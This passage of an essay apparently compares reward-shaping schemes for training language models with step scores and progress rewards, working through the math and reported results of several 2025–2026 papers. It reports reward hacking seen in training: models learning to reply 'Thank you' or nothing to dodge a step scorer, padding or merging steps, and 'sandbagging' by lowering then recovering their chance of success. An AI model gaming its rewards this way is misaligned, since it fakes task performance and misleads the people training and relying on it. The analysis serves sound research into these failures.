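The *Delta* rule pays for differences between neighbouring scores. Write p₁ for the score of the first step, p₂ for the second, and so on. In a solution with K steps, the rewards are:

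- for each step k before step K − 1: pₖ − pₖ₊₁
- for step K − 1: its own score
- for step K, the last: 0, because the reward for the answer covers it

With four steps, the total is

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + p₃ + 0 = p₁

If the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. However many steps the model writes, the step rewards add up to the first step's score, which is at most 1.

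This stops the total from growing with length, but it doesn't meet the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged. Those conditions require the term left after cancelling to depend only on the starting state, which here is the question. Delta leaves the score of the first step, which the model chooses. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a reward of 5 and multiplied the step rewards by 1. Suppose a conventional opening scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 60% of the time, while an unusual one scores 0.5 and succeeds 68% of the time. The expected total reward is 0.95 + 3 = 3.95 for the conventional opening and 0.5 + 3.4 = 3.9 for the unusual one, so maximizing reward favors the opening that fails more often.

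Later steps are affected as well as the first. The training method credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward, which equals the step's own score plus the reward for the answer. The deduction that should cancel the score goes to the previous step, which the model has already written. So every step before the last gets credit for its own score but not for the scores of later steps.

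Subtracting in the other direction would have solved this. If each step's reward were its own score minus the previous step's score, and the question and the finished solution both counted as 0, all the scores would cancel when the rewards were added up.

Gao and colleagues compared the combination of Clip and Delta with the outcome reward alone on six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and the combination helped slightly. When the models sampled their solutions at random, it raised accuracy on MATH by 0.4 to 1.8 points. When the models always picked the most likely next word, as in the table, the change ranged from −0.4 to +0.9 points. Clip and Delta clearly prevent the damage caused by simply adding up step scores, but there is only weak evidence that step scores improve much on the outcome reward alone.

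### Judging a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes the problem to adding up the step scores. It instead gives a solution the score of its lowest-scoring step, so a solution with three steps at 0.9 scores 0.9, and one with five steps at 0.8 scores 0.8. Adding a step can never raise the score. Developers already use the minimum to choose the best of several finished solutions, and it makes sense for proofs because one false step can ruin a proof.

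The rule also determines the credit for each step. If four steps score 0.9, 0.7, −0.4 and 0.6, the first three are each credited with −0.4, because the first two led up to the mistake in the third, and the fourth gets 0. To apply the rule without rewriting the training program, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, and then add the results as usual.

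Taking the minimum of the step scores works better when they measure whether each step is correct than when they estimate the chance of eventual success. After the first step of a hard problem, that chance may be only 0.2, so the whole solution would score at most 0.2 even if it succeeded. Cheng and colleagues' scorer learned from people's judgements of whether each step was correct, so the minimum suits its scores.

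One of their examples shows how summing step scores can fail even without padding. A model asked to rotate a complex number wrote three steps of preparation followed by six steps of solution, some of them mistaken. The preparation scored well. Training on the summed scores made the preparation more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, so the model was learning to prepare without ever solving anything. Training on the minimum score instead made all nine steps less likely, with the largest decrease for the first mistaken step.

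In the main experiment, three models were trained on about 8,000 competition problems. One version of each model got only the outcome reward, and another got only the step scores. A third got the step scores for every problem and the outcome reward for one problem in ten. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Model | Untrained | Outcome reward | Step scores (minimum) | Both |
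|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Models trained on step scores alone did about as well as models trained on checked answers, and they reached the same accuracy on one of the tests in roughly 30% of the training steps. When the researchers added the scores up instead, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy had fallen to around 30%, well below that of the untrained model.

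The advantage of using both rewards is less certain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the five-point lead over the outcome reward alone comes from one test, AMC23, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60% with the outcome reward. The lead averages 0.6 points on the other four tests. Cheng and colleagues also report results for the best saved version of each model, which favors any method that breaks down later in training.

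Training on step scores alone broke down at about training step 270, when the scores kept rising but the number of right answers dropped sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing at all. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it can't detect that no solution will follow, and a polite phrase contains no mistake to penalize. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent this, because extra steps can never raise the minimum. The surest way to avoid a bad step is therefore to write almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run without checked answers. Checking the answers to one problem in ten was enough to prevent it.

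They ran into two other failures. One way of calculating the average reward used for comparison penalised solutions with more steps, so the model wrote each solution as a single enormous step. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

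### Paying for changes in the chance of success

When the scores are chances of success, a developer can reward the model for the change in score from one point to the next. A passage that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5 gets a reward of 0.3, and padding that leaves it at 0.5 gets no reward.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, estimate the chance by trial. They stop the model at several points in its solution, have it answer immediately several times, and take the fraction of right answers. (This may be lower than its chance if it went on working.) Each passage of the solution is then credited with the outcome reward plus 0.3 times

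γ · (chance after the passage) − (chance before it)

Here γ falls from 1 for the shortest passages to 0.9 for long ones. A long passage that raises the chance from 0.2 to 0.5 gets 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25 instead of 0.3 before the multiplication, and a long passage that leaves the chance at 0.8 gets −0.08.

With a γ that depends on length, the intermediate terms no longer cancel, and the best policy can change. Ai and colleagues intend this, because the original reward ignores the cost of writing. Their aim is reasonable: if users pay for every word, brevity is worth something to them whatever the answer, so it belongs in the reward. But the penalty for length grows with the chance of success, so the same long passage is penalized more near the end of a solution than at the beginning. Ai and colleagues want to encourage breakthroughs at the difficult early stage, but a user who pays by the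 word pays the same rate throughout.

Ai and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method, MRT, which credits each passage with the final outcome minus the chance of success at that point. Suppose one solution goes from 0.5 to 0.5 and then succeeds, while another falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then succeeds. The credits add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the first and 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for the second. The model therefore gets more credit by lowering its chance of success and then recovering, as the bicycle did by circling. They call this sandbagging. Rewarding the change in the chance of success gives both solutions 0.5. Ai and colleagues also write that the intermediate chances cancel in MRT's total, but in the formula they give, none of them do.

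On five maths tests, three models trained with SHAPE had average accuracies of 54.7%, 59.4% and 77.5%, compared with 52.1%, 55.6% and 74.4% when trained on outcomes alone. Their solutions were also 23% to 32% shorter. These figures don't isolate the effect of rewarding differences, because the method also penalizes length and gives extra credit to the words where the model was most uncertain.

Rewards for progress can also guide *agents*, language models that act over many turns by using tools or talking to people. In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) trained a controller that chooses an agent's next operation, such as searching for information or checking, revising or submitting a result. They proved that rewarding changes in potential leaves the best policy unchanged here too, but a bonus for a particular operation, such as checking, can change it.

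In their experiments, however, Yi and Song used neither, relying only on a score for the finished task. Result quality rose by 18.2 points on a set of customer-service tasks, 13.2 points on database tasks and 10 points on coding. This is evidence that outcome rewards can be enough, at least when the controller has only a few operations to choose from. The same scoring procedure supplied the training rewards and the test results, so part of the gain may come from learning what that procedure scores highly.

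In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did reward differences. They used conversations in which two agents have to agree on a plan. In one, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a presentation, and the right plan depends on whether she can attend, which only she knows. Every scenario has two versions that differ in one such private fact, and no plan is right in both.

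After each turn, the researchers ask the agent, outside the conversation, what plan it would record if the conversation ended there. A program gives this plan a potential of 0.25 if it works in the agent's own version. Once the private fact has been revealed, the program adds 0.10 if the plan formed in the other version would not have worked in this one. The agent's reward at each turn is the change in potential, which is 0 at the beginning and the end.

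Suppose Leo first assumes that Maya will present, but she can't attend. His tentative plan has a potential of 0. He asks her, finds out, and changes the plan, which earns 0.35. If the conversation ends with a full reward of 1, the last turn earns 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The total is still 1, even though the potentials only record whether a plan passes certain checks and don't estimate its chance of success.

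An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 384 conversations reached a sound plan, supported by what the two agents had said, in 28.3% of 240 test tasks, up from 20.4% before training. With the same learning method but the whole reward given at the end, the model reached 25%, and with another common method it reached 26.3%. When Kang and colleagues kept the credits but shuffled them among the turns, success fell to 26.3%, which suggests that the timing matters. But the new method's lead over the alternatives is only five to eight tasks.

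### Paying for partial progress

Kang and colleagues could let the potentials cancel because their learning method credits each turn separately. Many developers use a simpler method, GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. If every attempt fails, a pass-or-fail reward is 0 for all of them, so no attempt differs from the average and the model has nothing to learn from.

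On long tasks, all the attempts in a group often fail. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 66% of groups. If it succeeds 1% of the time, all eight fail in 92% of groups. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) give these figures in *TEV* to explain why they reward progress. They trained with 24 attempts per task, which reduces the shares to 29% and 79% but takes three times as much compute.

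Their tasks involve files on a computer, such as rebuilding a company's sales database from damaged records. They generate each task by creating the correct files and then damaging them, so a program can compare the agent's work with the correct version after every turn and compute a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. Each part of the work counts only to the extent that the parts it depends on are correct, and Φ falls if the agent destroys something it had finished.

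The agent earns 0.25 times the change in Φ at each turn, but the final Φ is not reset to zero. The changes therefore add up to 0.25 times the final Φ, and the whole attempt earns

(1 if the agent passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 · (final Φ)

Resetting the last term would have preserved the best policy, but every failed attempt would then total 0 again. Hu and colleagues keep the term so that an attempt that finished most of the work ranks above one that did nothing.

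The extra reward can change what the agent should do. A pass always earns 1.25 and a failure at most 0.25, so a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one. (The finished work counts twice in the 1.25, but every pass gets the same extra 0.25.) But when success is uncertain, an approach that passes less often can have a higher average reward, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a cautious approach always completes 90% of the work and never passes, for a reward of 0.225. A bold approach passes 15% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing useful, for an average of 0.15 × 1.25, or about 0.19. The agent will choose the cautious approach even though it never passes. The bold approach has the higher average only if it passes more than 18% of the time.

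Whether the extra reward for partial progress is a fault depends on whether the user can use unfinished work. If a database with nine of its ten tables correct is useful, partial progress has terminal value, and the pass-or-fail reward was too strict. If the user has to throw the database away, the extra term rewards progress that is only a means to a finished one.

Hu and colleagues compared the rewards on a 9-billion-parameter model, using 18 difficult tasks that give partial credit. The model attempted each task five times.

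| Reward in training | Average mark | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail, plus Φ at every turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail, plus 0.25 × change in Φ | 0.29 | 2 of 18 |

Rewarding progress raised the average mark, while the pass-or-fail reward did not. Rewarding the level of Φ at every turn, which repeats the mistake in the doorway example, led to longer attempts, and more of them reached the length limit before the agent submitted its work. The average mark was the same as when changes in Φ were rewarded, and one extra task is too little evidence that rewarding changes is better. The results suggest that this model needed some reward for progress, but most of the measured gain is in partial marks, which are close to what the extra term rewards.

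The case for the extra term is strongest at the start of training, when nearly every attempt fails. Once some attempts in most groups pass, the model can learn from those successes, but the incentive to play safe lasts until the 0.25 is removed.
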